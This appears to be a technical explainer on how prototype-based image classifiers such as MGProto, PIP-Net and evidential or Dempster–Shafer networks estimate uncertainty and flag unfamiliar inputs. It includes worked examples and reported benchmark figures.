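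A single Gaussian per class can cause a different problem. Suppose the 7s with a crossbar cluster around −3 in one direction and those without it around +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of all the 7s together is the variance within the clusters plus the variance between their centres:

0.25 + 9 = 9.25

A single Gaussian fitted to them would be centred at 0, with a standard deviation of about 3. Prototypes drawn near the centre would not correspond to any 7 that people write. An unusual image encoded at 0 would also be closer to the centre than every training image, so it would get a quantile of 0, the lowest possible uncertainty. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* similarly objects that a single Gaussian can stretch across empty space when the data form several separate clusters. Joint training may make this less likely in Prob-PSENN,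 because L_fit also encourages the encoder to arrange each class in one cloud. The published samples do look like varied, recognisable digits.

### Small latent spaces

Vadillo and colleagues found distributions over prototypes hard to model in high-dimensional spaces, so their experiments use two, five or ten dimensions, whereas ProtoPNet's vectors have at least 128. In one of their tests, Prob-PSENN was 89 per cent accurate on 47 classes of handwritten letters and digits, but these images are small and simple compared with X-rays or photographs of birds.

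The geometry of Gaussians probably contributes to the difficulty. With a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the average squared distance from the centre to a drawn prototype equals the number of dimensions. In two dimensions the average is 2, and about four draws in ten have a squared distance below 1. In 128 dimensions the average is 128, and even the nearest of 50 draws is typically at about 95. An image exactly at the centre of its class would therefore appear to match none of the drawn prototypes closely, which defeats the purpose of showing them. Narrower Gaussians would bring the draws closer but would no longer cover the variety within the class.

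### Varying the network instead of the prototypes

Prob-PSENN keeps its encoder fixed, so its measures cannot show whether another training run would have placed the image elsewhere in latent space. Vadillo and colleagues suggest also putting distributions on the rest of the network's parameters, which could reveal uncertainty about the encoding.

Dropout sampling is a simpler way to vary the rest of the network. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent the network from relying too heavily on particular combinations of them. Dropout sampling keeps switching off random units when the trained network classifies new images. Running the same image through the network several times then gives several predictions, and their spread estimates the uncertainty. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that this approximates a Bayesian calculation over the network's weights.

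When a prototype network is run several times with dropout, its stored prototypes stay the same. If the dropout is in the encoder, the image's patch vectors vary, and so do their distances to the prototypes. A user could see that a wing match scored between 4.2 and 4.6 in ten runs while a head match ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. If the dropout comes after the similarity scores, the matches do not change and only their effect on the class varies, so sampling gives no information about the explanation.

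*ProtoAL* (Santos and de Carvalho, 2024) also uses dropout sampling in a ProtoPNet, but to reduce the number of medical images that experts have to label. The network was trained on photographs of the retina to distinguish healthy eyes from those damaged by diabetes, with six prototypes for each class. Training started with 100 labelled images. In each round, the network processed the unlabelled images several times with dropout on, and the images with the most uncertain predictions were labelled and added to the training data. The best configuration used ten runs per image and added 30 images per round.

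After using labels for 581 of the 759 training images (77 per cent), the network performed as well on validation data as a ProtoPNet trained on all of them. On the test set, choosing images by uncertainty gave an accuracy of 81.5 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for choosing them at random, a difference of four images out of 238. An ordinary network without prototypes, trained on all the images, reached 86.6 per cent. The experiment provides weak evidence that dropout sampling can find useful training images, but no evidence about whether it can identify unreliable explanations. Santos and de Carvalho did not use dropout sampling to attach uncertainty estimates to the similarity scores or the displayed patches.

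Dropout sampling also has general drawbacks. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of methods for AI safety, estimates that the method takes 20 to 100 times as much computation as a single run. The survey describes it as an implicit ensemble whose members share most of their parameters, so it explores fewer alternatives than training separate networks would. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that dropout's uncertainty estimates are less well calibrated than those of ensembles, largely because they depend on the share of units switched off. Changing that share could make the same explanation look more or less certain.

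A more recent design uses uncertainty during training to make prototypes more stable. Shin, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PINet*, give the network empty inputs and rough guidance about location. Training compares the resulting "uncertain" representations with those from real images, both in the encoder's features and in their similarity to the prototypes. On photographs of birds and cars, they report robust accuracy and localisation under noisy conditions. More stable matches would address the drift described earlier, but users would still need a measure of uncertainty to know which of the remaining matches to doubt.

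## Can the network notice an input that none of its prototypes describes?

Prob-PSENN's distance quantile flags an image that lies unusually far from every class, but the model compares whole images in a latent space of at most ten dimensions. A part-prototype network must compare hundreds of patches in a much larger space, and many of them show background even in an ordinary photograph. If such a network can detect that no prototype fits, it can abstain by passing the image to a person instead of making a prediction.

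### Adding up only positive evidence

The simplest way to let a prototype network abstain is to stop turning its class scores into probabilities. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) presents a part-prototype network that can give every class a score of zero.

PIP-Net's encoder divides a photograph into a grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 overlapping patches. For each patch, softmax divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes, so each share can be read as the probability that the patch shows that prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest share in any patch. The score of a class is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that cannot be negative and is usually zero.

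Suppose a dog breed has three prototypes with weights of 5, 4 and 3. If their presence scores in a photograph are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the breed gets 4.5 + 3.2 + 0.6 = 8.3 points. In a photograph of a car, the presence scores might be 0.02, 0.01 and 0. PIP-Net ignores presence scores below 0.1 when it classifies, so the breed gets no points.

These raw scores differ between two situations that look the same after softmax. If a photograph shows two dogs of different breeds, both breeds might score 8. If it shows a car, both score 0. Softmax over the two breeds would give each breed 50 per cent in both cases.

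The network still needs softmax during training because the loss requires probabilities, but the usual ways of rescaling the totals beforehand would distort what zero and near-zero scores mean. Batch normalisation subtracts an average, so an absent part no longer has a value of zero. Dividing the presence scores by their overall length keeps zeros at zero but enlarges faint traces. The car's scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would become 0.89, 0.45 and 0, which looks like a strong match. Nauta and colleagues instead train on log(s² + 1), where s is the class score. This value is zero when s is zero, and the logarithm reduces the gain from ever larger weights.

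To test detection, researchers set a threshold for each class so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, then measured what percentage of unfamiliar images also passed, where lower is better. A network trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog let through 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

The design makes a zero score possible but does not guarantee one for an unfamiliar image. The network now applies softmax to each patch's prototype scores instead of to the class scores, and the result still depends only on the differences between scores. A patch unlike every prototype can therefore get a high share for whichever one it resembles slightly more than the rest. Prototypes with no weight for any class probably help. One version of PIP-Net for pets had 768 prototypes, of which only about 172 had a weight for any breed, so the other 596 or so could match patches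 of cars and buildings without raising any class score.

The class scores also have no common scale. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) criticises PIP-Net for not constraining the size of its weights, and finds that the weights are unbalanced and overemphasise less important prototypes. A presence score of 0.2 would add 4 to a class score if the weight were 20, but only 0.4 if it were 2. A user therefore cannot tell whether a class score of 4 is strong evidence without knowing the class, which is one reason to set a separate threshold for each class.

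### Why a tree cannot abstain as easily

In PIP-Net, a missing part adds nothing to any class, but in a ProtoTree, which is a decision tree of prototypes, it counts as evidence because it sends the image down the other branch. Every path through the tree ends at a leaf, so even an image with no known part gets a prediction.

Nauta and Seifert's suggestion to leave the "nothing found" leaf untrained works only for images that match none of the prototypes on the path to that leaf. An image of a car whose headlight resembles an eye would take a different branch and end in an ordinary leaf.

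Other models that reason from absence have a similar problem. The network in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* uses the absence of water in the background as evidence for a cardinal, a bird often photographed away from the coast. A photograph of an office also contains no water, so it could provide the same evidence.

### A mixture of prototypes for each class

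*Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents MGProto, a model that describes each class by a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of ten bell-shaped distributions. Each distribution is a prototype for a part. The model abstains when an image fits none of the classes well.

All the clouds have the same fixed width, chosen so that the formula for a Gaussian reduces to something very simple. If D is the squared distance between a patch and the centre of a prototype, the patch's likelihood is:

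likelihood = e^(−πD)

It is 1 at the centre and falls to 0.73 at D = 0.1, 0.04 at D = 1 and 0.002 at D = 2. As in ProtoPNet, each prototype keeps only its best patch, here out of 196. The class density is the weighted sum of these best likelihoods:

p(x | c) = Σₘ wₘ e^(−πDₘ)

Dₘ is the smallest squared distance between prototype m and any patch, and the weights wₘ add up to 1 within each class. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in a class as its density divided by the sum of the densities of all classes. MGProto also uses this sum to measure how familiar the image is.

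The table shows three invented images and two classes. For simplicity, all the prototypes of a class are equally far from their best patch.

| Image | D for class A | D for class B | Density A | Density B | Confidence in A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.730 | 0.043 | 94% | 0.774 |
| Between A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 50% | 1.067 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 96% | 0.002 |

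The unfamiliar image gets the highest confidence of the three, which is as misleading as in the earlier softmax examples. But its sum is about 400 times smaller than the typical image's, so a threshold on the sum would detect it.

Because the weights add up to 1, MGProto also avoids counting the same evidence many times. In the earlier ProtoPNet example, ten matches at D = 0.1 for class A and ten at D = 0.2 for class B gave a confidence of 99.99 per cent in class A. With the same distances, MGProto's densities are 0.73 and 0.53, and the confidence is 58 per cent whether each class has one prototype or ten.

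The class density is better read as a familiarity score that needs a threshold chosen from data. Despite its name, it is not a probability density over images, because taking the best patch separately for each prototype breaks the rule that the total probability must be 1. MGProto learns the centres and the weights, but because the width is fixed, it does not learn how much the appearance of a part varies.

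### Fitting the mixture and tying it to images

MGProto fits its prototypes with a modified form of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for mixtures that alternates between assigning data to clouds and adjusting the clouds. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each training image, the software stores the patch vectors that best match the prototypes of the image's class. The memory holds 800 vectors per bird species.
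2. It divides each stored vector among the prototypes of its class. A vector at D = 0.1 from one prototype and D = 0.5 from another, with equal weights, belongs 78 per cent to the nearer one and 22 per cent to the other.
3. Each prototype's weight becomes its average share of the stored vectors.
4. The centres move to fit the vectors assigned to them, with a penalty for lying close to one another.
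5. The software then holds the prototypes fixed while it trains the encoder, and the cycle repeats.

At the end of training, MGProto projects each centre onto a training patch, as ProtoPNet does. According to Wang and colleagues, ProtoPNet loses much of its accuracy in this step because its prototypes lie far from any real patch. MGProto's centres already lie inside clusters of real patches, and its accuracy hardly changes.

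The final MGProto model classified birds, dogs and cars more accurately than ProtoPNet. On uncropped bird photographs, with a ResNet34 encoder, it reached 82.2 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for ProtoPNet, 77.8 per cent for the model of Huang and colleagues and 76.0 per cent for an ordinary network. On dog breeds, MGProto reached 83.6 per cent and ProtoPNet 73.4 per cent. On cars, with ResNet50, MGProto reached 89.2 per cent and ProtoPNet 86.1 per cent.

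The mixture accounts for only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also added a loss that improves the encoder's features and a procedure that makes prototypes learn from less conspicuous parts of the bird. Without these two additions, accuracy on birds was 79.6 per cent. Adding only the procedure to ProtoPNet raised its accuracy from 72.4 to 76.5 per cent.

It is also doubtful that the ten prototypes of a class describe ten different things. Wang and colleagues report that their penalty increases the average distance between prototypes of the same bird species from 0.06 to 0.15. If these distances are on the same scale as the likelihood formula, a patch at the centre of one prototype would still have a likelihood of about 0.93 under another. Keeping only the most heavily weighted prototype of each species reduced accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, from 82.2 to 80.5 per cent, which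 is consistent with the prototypes overlapping. However, the prototypes stay on the same body part more reliably than those of earlier models. With a VGG19 encoder, their consistency score was 93.2 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for the model of Huang and colleagues.

### How many unfamiliar images get through

Wang and colleagues repeated PIP-Net's detection test using the sum of the class densities. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

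| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | PIP-Net | MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Pets | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Pets | Birds | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9 | 0.08 |

MGProto did better on all six pairs, though its advantage was small when a network trained on birds was given images of pets. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the densities, because the two networks also differ in their training and their method for setting thresholds.

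A harder test compares MGProto with methods designed specifically to detect unfamiliar images. All of them used the same type of encoder, trained on ten kinds of object, and were then tested on images from five other collections. The figures are again percentages of unfamiliar images accepted.

| Method | House numbers | Places | Scenes (LSUN) | Scenes (iSUN) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
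| Softmax confidence | 59.7 | 62.5 | 51.9 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 83.5 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 37.9 |
| GEM | 37.4 | 38.4 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 | 25.6 |
| NCA | 14.3 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| MGProto | 28.6 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 28.2 | 12.3 | 23.8 |

MGProto accepted far fewer unfamiliar images than softmax confidence did and nearly matched NCA, the best specialised method. Users can therefore get a model that also shows its prototypes without losing much detection. However, MGProto still accepted almost a quarter of the unfamiliar images.

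Wang and colleagues also say that MGProto greatly outperforms GEM, which describes each class with a single Gaussian, and they attribute this to the mixture. Their figures do not support such a strong claim, because the averages differ by less than 2 percentage points and GEM did better on two of the five collections.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from a class centre after adjusting for the spread in each direction. It was the best method in the table for house numbers and one collection of scenes, and the worst for the other scenes and for places. A good result on one kind of unfamiliar image is therefore weak evidence of how well the method will work on another.

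### Other shapes for a prototype

MGProto's clouds are round and equally wide, but prototypes can take other shapes. Li and colleagues compared four in otherwise identical ProtoPNet-style networks:

- Euclidean prototypes are points, as in ProtoPNet, and the score depends on distance.
- Cosine prototypes are directions, and the score depends on the angle between vectors.
- Gaussian prototypes are clouds whose widths the network learns.
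- HyperPG prototypes, which Li and colleagues introduced, combine the last two ideas. Each has a direction, called the anchor, and a bell curve over cosine similarities to that anchor.

The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Prototype | Birds, DenseNet-121 | Cars, ResNet50 | Flowers, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 75.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Euclidean | 33.6 | 36.2 | 15.0 |
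| Gaussian | 45.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Cosine | 68.7 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| HyperPG | 70.7 | 79.0 | 87.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean result arises because all points in a space with many dimensions are far from one another, which makes distance less informative. But ProtoPNet also uses Euclidean prototypes, and it reaches 86.1 per cent on cars in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The 36.2 per cent in the table probably reflects training settings that suit the other shapes better, so the experiment mainly shows that directions are easier to train. The results also depend on the encoder. With a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, Gaussian prototypes reached only 4.2 per cent on birds, while HyperPG reached 72.9 per cent.

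Li and colleagues did not test whether any of these shapes detects unfamiliar images, and they leave outlier detection to future work. HyperPG might have trouble detecting outliers. If its bell curve has a mean of 0.8, a patch with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the anchor scores higher than one that points exactly along the anchor. The highest-scoring patches therefore form a ring around the anchor, which can include directions where no training patch lay.

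The risk is greatest when the mean is close to 0. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the anchor and a random direction averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A prototype with a mean of 0 and a width of 0.1 would therefore respond strongly to most random vectors.

Two other designs let a user see what kinds of input a network has learned to represent. ProtoFlow, which Zachariah Carmichael and others published in 2024, uses an invertible network, one that can run backwards without losing information. It represents each class with a Gaussian mixture in latent space. Software can draw a point from a prototype's distribution and run the network backwards to turn it into an image exactly, without a separately trained decoder. Carmichael and his co-authors report accuracy comparable to that of existing prototype networks.

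Orglmeister and colleagues built ProtoDistVAE for explainable out-of-distribution detection. The model surrounds each whole-image prototype with a region of familiar inputs, and a decoder can turn points in that region into pictures. In their test, most unfamiliar images landed between the prototypes of different classes.

### When strange inputs look likely

That result shows a weakness in adding up densities. Suppose two classes each have one prototype. If the prototypes are 2 units apart, an input halfway between them has a density sum of only 0.09, so a threshold would catch it. If they are 0.5 apart, the halfway input has a sum of 1.64, which is higher than the 1.46 for an input exactly at one of the prototypes. With MGProto's fixed width, the halfway input has the higher sum whenever two such prototypes are less than about 0.9 apart.

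The sum therefore tends to be higher for images that resemble several classes. Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow with a sum of 2.429. Each class can contribute at most 1, so at least three species must have fitted the photograph to some degree. An unknown sparrow that resembles many of the known ones could easily score higher than a distinctive-looking known bird.

A more general objection is that a Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, but in many dimensions samples almost never fall there, as with Prob-PSENN. In MGProto's 64 dimensions, a point drawn from one of the Gaussians would typically have a squared distance of about 10 from the centre and a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 1 at the centre. If real patches were spread out like this, a bland image that happened to fall at the centre would have a higher likelihood than any of them, and so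 be scored as more familiar.

This happens in practice with models that estimate the density of whole images. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that invertible networks trained on photographs of objects can give pictures of house numbers a higher density than the photographs themselves. An invertible network calculates the density of an image x from its latent vector z:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

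The last term measures how much the network stretches or compresses the space around the image. It can be large for smooth pictures with little detail, whatever they show, and can then outweigh a poor fit to the prototypes. ProtoFlow uses such a network, so a low density there would also be an uncertain sign that the image is unfamiliar.

MGProto avoids this particular problem because it measures density over 64 features instead of about 150,000 pixel values, and the encoder has learned features that distinguish the classes. The stored patches also appear to lie much closer to the prototypes than points drawn from the clouds would. MGProto did much better on house numbers than softmax confidence, but worse than Mahalanobis distance or NCA.

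An encoder trained to tell birds apart can discard the features that would mark another image as unusual. If it reduces a red car and a red bird to "smooth and red", no later calculation on its output can tell them apart. An invertible network keeps all the information, so the density it assigns to an image also depends on details unrelated to the class.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar objects

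Part prototypes add a difficulty because an unfamiliar object can contain familiar parts. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) reports how a network trained on cats and dogs scored images of other things. The images without animals scored zero for every breed, but a water buffalo received low, nonzero scores because it looks a little like one of the black dogs.

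They consider this reasonable, and in one sense it is, because a graded score shows that the buffalo is more like a dog than a car is. But a user deciding whether to accept a prediction still needs a cut-off, and any cut-off low enough to accept a partly hidden dog may also accept the buffalo.

PIP-Net and MGProto both keep only each prototype's best patch, so the rest of the image cannot lower the score. A photograph with a well-lit sparrow in one corner and an unknown machine everywhere else can score as high as a photograph of the sparrow alone. This is useful for identifying birds, because backgrounds vary, but it could be dangerous in medicine, where a doctor would also want to know whether the image contains anything unfamiliar. If a chest X-ray shows an abnormality absent from the training set alongside normal ribs and lungs that match their prototypes, the familiar parts may raise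 the sum of the densities enough for the image to pass.

A missing part also has little effect. If a prototype with a weight of 0.1 finds no match while the other nine match perfectly, the density of the class falls only from 1 to 0.9.

Detection therefore depends heavily on how unfamiliar the image is. When MGProto was trained on birds, images of pets were about 150 times as likely as images of cars to go unflagged. Wang and colleagues note that this agrees with human intuition, since a dog, unlike a car, has eyes, legs and perhaps a background similar to a bird's. These experiments do not cover the hardest case, a bird of a species the network has not seen. One could test this by training the network on 150 of the 200 species and checking whether it flags birds from the other 50. Until someone reports such a result, the low figures for cars are little guide to how the method would perform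 for an ornithologist, who would rarely give it a picture of a car.

A network can also mistake a familiar object for an unfamiliar one. Nauta and Seifert describe a test in which cropping or rotating a photograph made ProtoPNet find different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree's decision path did not change. If a density-based network's matches are as sensitive as ProtoPNet's, it could flag an ordinary bird as unfamiliar because of its pose.

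### What the flag tells a user

A flag means that the image fits the prototypes less well than most familiar images do. The chance that a flagged image is unfamiliar also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs sent to the bird network show pets and the rest show birds. At the threshold in the test, MGProto would flag about 92 of the pets, but also 5 per cent of the 9,900 birds, or 495. Only about one flagged photograph in six would show a pet. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more pets.

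A flag also does not show which feature is unfamiliar. For MGProto, Wang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Keeshond, a breed of dog. Its sum falls below the bird network's threshold. The network abstains because the photograph fits none of the 200 species, and a person has to look at it to find out that it shows a dog. With an unusual X-ray, the reason might be a rare disease, a metal implant or a badly positioned patient, and each requires a different response.

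The software could compare each match with its usual strength. If the wing prototype of a species normally has a likelihood of around 0.7 and reaches only 0.01 in this photograph, while the head matches as well as usual, the software could direct the user to the wing, although the comparison would not show whether the wing is unfamiliar or hidden behind a branch. This would be more useful than highlighting every patch that is far from all the prototypes, which would not solve the problem because the background of an ordinary photograph is also far from them.

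*Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (Dreyer, 2024) presents a method for ordinary image networks that identifies which learned concepts a trained network used for a prediction and compares this pattern with a prototype, the typical pattern for the class. The method uses the size of the difference to detect outliers, and the concepts that differ most indicate what is unusual about the image. Because the method is post-hoc, its prototypes play no part in the network's decision. In a part-prototype network, the same comparison could use the match scores that determine the class.

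## How can a prototype network leave room for "I do not know"?

MGProto computes class probabilities that add up to 1 and then uses a separate threshold to decide whether to discard them. Other prototype networks output a value for uncertainty alongside the values for the classes. For example, a photograph might get 0.10 for one sparrow species, 0.05 for another and 0.85 for "could be any species".

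### Belief that no class receives

Thierry Denoeux introduced a classifier of this kind in 2000. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without being split among them. With ordinary probability, someone who knows nothing about a bird would have to give two possible species 50 per cent each, but with Dempster–Shafer theory they can assign all 100 per cent to "either species".

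Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, describe the steps. The classifier measures the distance d from the input to each prototype and converts it into a support:

support = α e^(−γd²)

The constant γ determines how quickly support falls with distance, and α is the support at distance zero. Because α is always below 1, even a perfect match leaves some doubt. The support goes to the prototype's class and the remainder to "any class". With α = 0.9 and γ = 1, squared distances of 0.12, 1.1 and 2.9 give supports of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05.

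Dempster's rule then combines the prototypes. Suppose one prototype supports class A with 0.8 and another supports class B with 0.3. The rule multiplies every pair of amounts:

| | B: 0.3 | Any class: 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: 0.8** | contradiction: 0.24 | A: 0.56 |
| **Any class: 0.2** | B: 0.06 | any class: 0.14 |

"A" and "any class" are compatible, and together they support A. "A" and "B" contradict each other, so the rule discards the 0.24 assigned to that pair and divides each of the other three amounts by the remaining 0.76. The result is 0.74 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.18 unassigned.

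The next table adds two cases in which neither class is ahead.

| Support for A | Support for B | Belief in A | Belief in B | Unassigned | Discarded as contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Softmax would give each class 50 per cent in both of the lower rows. Here the unassigned belief shows that the input in the middle row resembles neither prototype, while the one in the bottom row resembles both. The squared distances of 100 and 110 that gave softmax a confidence of 99.995 per cent would leave almost all the belief unassigned.

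### When prototypes repeat the same evidence

Dempster's rule assumes that evidence is independent. Prototypes that respond to the same patch of feathers violate this assumption, and ProtoPNet has the same problem when it adds up its matches. One prototype with a support of 0.3 for A leaves 0.7 unassigned. Ten copies of it leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so belief in A rises from 0.3 to about 0.97 without any new information. To cancel the effect, training would have to reduce the support from each copy to about 0.035.

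Having many prototypes per class can also hide that an input is unfamiliar, because small supports add up. Rabie and colleagues use 20 prototypes per class. With two classes and a support of 0.05 from each of the 40 prototypes, the unassigned belief would be 0.22, compared with 0.90 for one prototype per class. The problem disappears when the input is farther from the prototypes, because the supports are then so close to zero that even 40 of them add up to little.

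Belief function theory has a correction called discounting, which multiplies the belief from a source by the source's reliability and moves the rest to "any class". Ling Huang (2023), in *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning*, uses it to combine several types of MRI scan for brain tumours, because some types are more reliable than others for a given part of the tumour. Discounting could also weaken the evidence from prototypes that tend to repeat one another. But a fixed reliability, like a single temperature, can't adjust for how much the repetition varies from image to image.

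### Radar pulses and lymphomas

Rabie and colleagues replaced the final layer of a signal-recognition network with Denoeux's prototypes and tested it on simulated radar pulses. They compared this network with a Bayesian version, which has probability distributions over its final-layer weights. Both networks could leave the most uncertain pulses unclassified.

When the networks classified 80 per cent of the pulses and declined the rest, the evidential network was correct on 95.0 per cent of those it classified in one dataset, 7.3 percentage points more than the Bayesian network. In the other dataset it was correct on 99.7 per cent, only 0.7 points more. Declining to classify some pulses raised accuracy most, by 46 points, when the noise was 100 times as strong as the signal. However, the researchers set one threshold for all noise levels, so the network may have rejected far more than a fifth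 of these pulses.

In networks trained in a single phase, the new layer lowered classification accuracy on four of the five datasets or combinations of datasets, in one case from 87.5 to 67.4 per cent. On the fifth, it raised accuracy from 81.1 to 91.4 per cent.

Rabie and colleagues call their measure epistemic uncertainty, but it also rises when the evidence conflicts. Their software gives each class a utility, which in the simplest case is the belief in that class plus a tenth of the unassigned belief. The uncertainty is 1 minus the highest utility. For the two lower rows of the earlier table, this gives 0.86 and 0.54. The second figure is high even though only 0.11 of the belief is unassigned, because the evidence is split between the classes. The tests concerned noise, which is normally a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and used kinds of pulse that the network had learned. The results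 show that the measure can identify unreliable predictions, but not that it can detect an unknown kind of pulse.

Huang's thesis applies the same idea to each small volume of a three-dimensional PET-CT scan. Prototypes in latent space determine how much belief goes to "lymphoma", how much to "no lymphoma" and how much to neither. A doctor could see where in the scan the network lacks evidence, which a single figure for the whole patient would not show.

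### Evidence as a learned count

Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, also draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, but its standard form has no prototypes. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which works like a count of past observations. Adding 1 to each count and dividing by the new total, S, gives each class's probability. The uncertainty is K/S, where K is the number of classes.

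With two classes and evidence of 8 for one and 0 for the other, the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent and the uncertainty is 0.2. Evidence of 49 for each class gives probabilities of 50 per cent and an uncertainty of 0.02. With no evidence for either class, the probabilities are also 50 per cent, but the uncertainty is 1.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, object that standard training penalises evidence only for the wrong classes. The network can lower its loss by producing ever more evidence for the right class, and it then produces large amounts for meaningless inputs too. Their version penalises evidence for every class and computes it from one prototype per class:

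evidence = log(1 + e^(γ(cos − m)))

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prototype, and γ and m are learned numbers. With γ = 20 and m = 0.5, a perfect match gives evidence of 10, and a vector at right angles to the prototype gives almost none. The formula caps the evidence, but the result does not depend on the vector's length, so an unfamiliar image gets the maximum evidence if its vector points in the prototype's direction.

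Tang and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and tested them on other medical images. If one unfamiliar image and one blood cell image are picked at random, the table shows the percentage of the time that the unfamiliar image received the higher uncertainty. Guessing would give 50%.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Standard evidential learning | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
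| Colorectal tissue | 45 | 31 | 72 |
| Kidney cells | 56 | 43 | 76 |
| Abdominal organs | 30 | 15 | 77 |

Standard evidential learning did worse than guessing on all three, so it was usually more certain about images of the wrong kind than about familiar ones. The new version did much better, though its lead was smaller on photographs of ten kinds of object, where it scored 88 to 94 per cent and the standard method scored 80 to 83. The new version also classified familiar images more accurately, by 7 points on blood cells and 10 on objects, so part of its advantage may come from a better encoder.

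### Does learned evidence measure ignorance?

Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman made a more basic criticism in 2022, arguing that this training cannot produce a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows, but the loss does not reward this. Maohao Shen and colleagues extended the argument in 2024.

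Suppose images that look the same are 4s in 70 per cent of cases and 9s in the rest. After ten labelled images, a simple count would give evidence of 7 for a 4 and 3 for a 9, and an uncertainty of 2/12, or 0.17. After 10,000 images, the uncertainty would be 0.0002. The network, however, minimises the average loss per image. If the proportions are the same in both training sets, that average is too, so the same amount of evidence minimises it.

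The weight of the penalty on evidence determines how much uncertainty remains. Without a penalty, the loss in Tang and colleagues' formula keeps falling as the evidence grows, and the uncertainty approaches zero however few images there are. They tested several weights on validation data and chose 0.5 for the object photographs and 0.1 for the blood cells.

Tang and colleagues defend the approach by deriving their loss from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations. They also prove a limit on how much the average loss on new images can exceed the loss on the training images. This justifies the penalty more clearly, but a limit on the loss does not show that the uncertainty is accurate. Their detection results are a better defence, because a number that is usually higher for unfamiliar images is useful even if it does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Shen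 and colleagues likewise interpret evidential methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

The same objection applies only partly to Denoeux's classifier. It learns α and γ by minimising an average loss, so a prototype that represents five training images can have the same α as one that represents 5,000. But a prototype's support must fall with distance, so the classifier always leaves most of the belief unassigned when an input is far from every prototype in latent space.

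### Prototypes for ambiguous cases

A network can also learn what doubtful inputs look like. *ProtoASNet* (Vaseli, Gu and colleagues, 2023) does this for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The network classifies ultrasound videos as showing no, early or significant stenosis. It has ten prototypes for each class and ten more for uncertainty. Each prototype represents part of a short clip, so it can capture how the valve moves as well as how it looks.

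Nobody labels the training videos as ambiguous. The network learns the extra prototypes through an abstention loss, which lets it see part of the right answer for a price. Similarity to the uncertainty prototypes determines a number a between 0 and 1, and training uses:

adjusted prediction = (1 − a) × prediction + a × right answer

loss = −log(adjusted probability of the right class) − λ log(1 − a)

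The last term is the price, and Vaseli and colleagues set λ to 0.3. The table shows what happens with and without help.

| Predicted probability of the right class | Loss with a = 0 | Adjusted probability with a = 0.5 | Loss with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Help increases the loss for the good prediction and reduces it for the bad one. Some help lowers the loss whenever the predicted probability of the right class is below 1/(1 + λ), which is 77 per cent for λ = 0.3. Training therefore moves the uncertainty prototypes towards clips that are hard for the network to classify. With a new patient there is no right answer to reveal, and a measures the doubt.

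Vaseli and colleagues project each uncertainty prototype onto a training clip, which can come from any class. In their example, a patient has significant stenosis, but the valve leaflets are hard to see. The uncertainty prototypes match the areas where the leaflets should be visible, and the software flags the video. A doctor could then record a new one.

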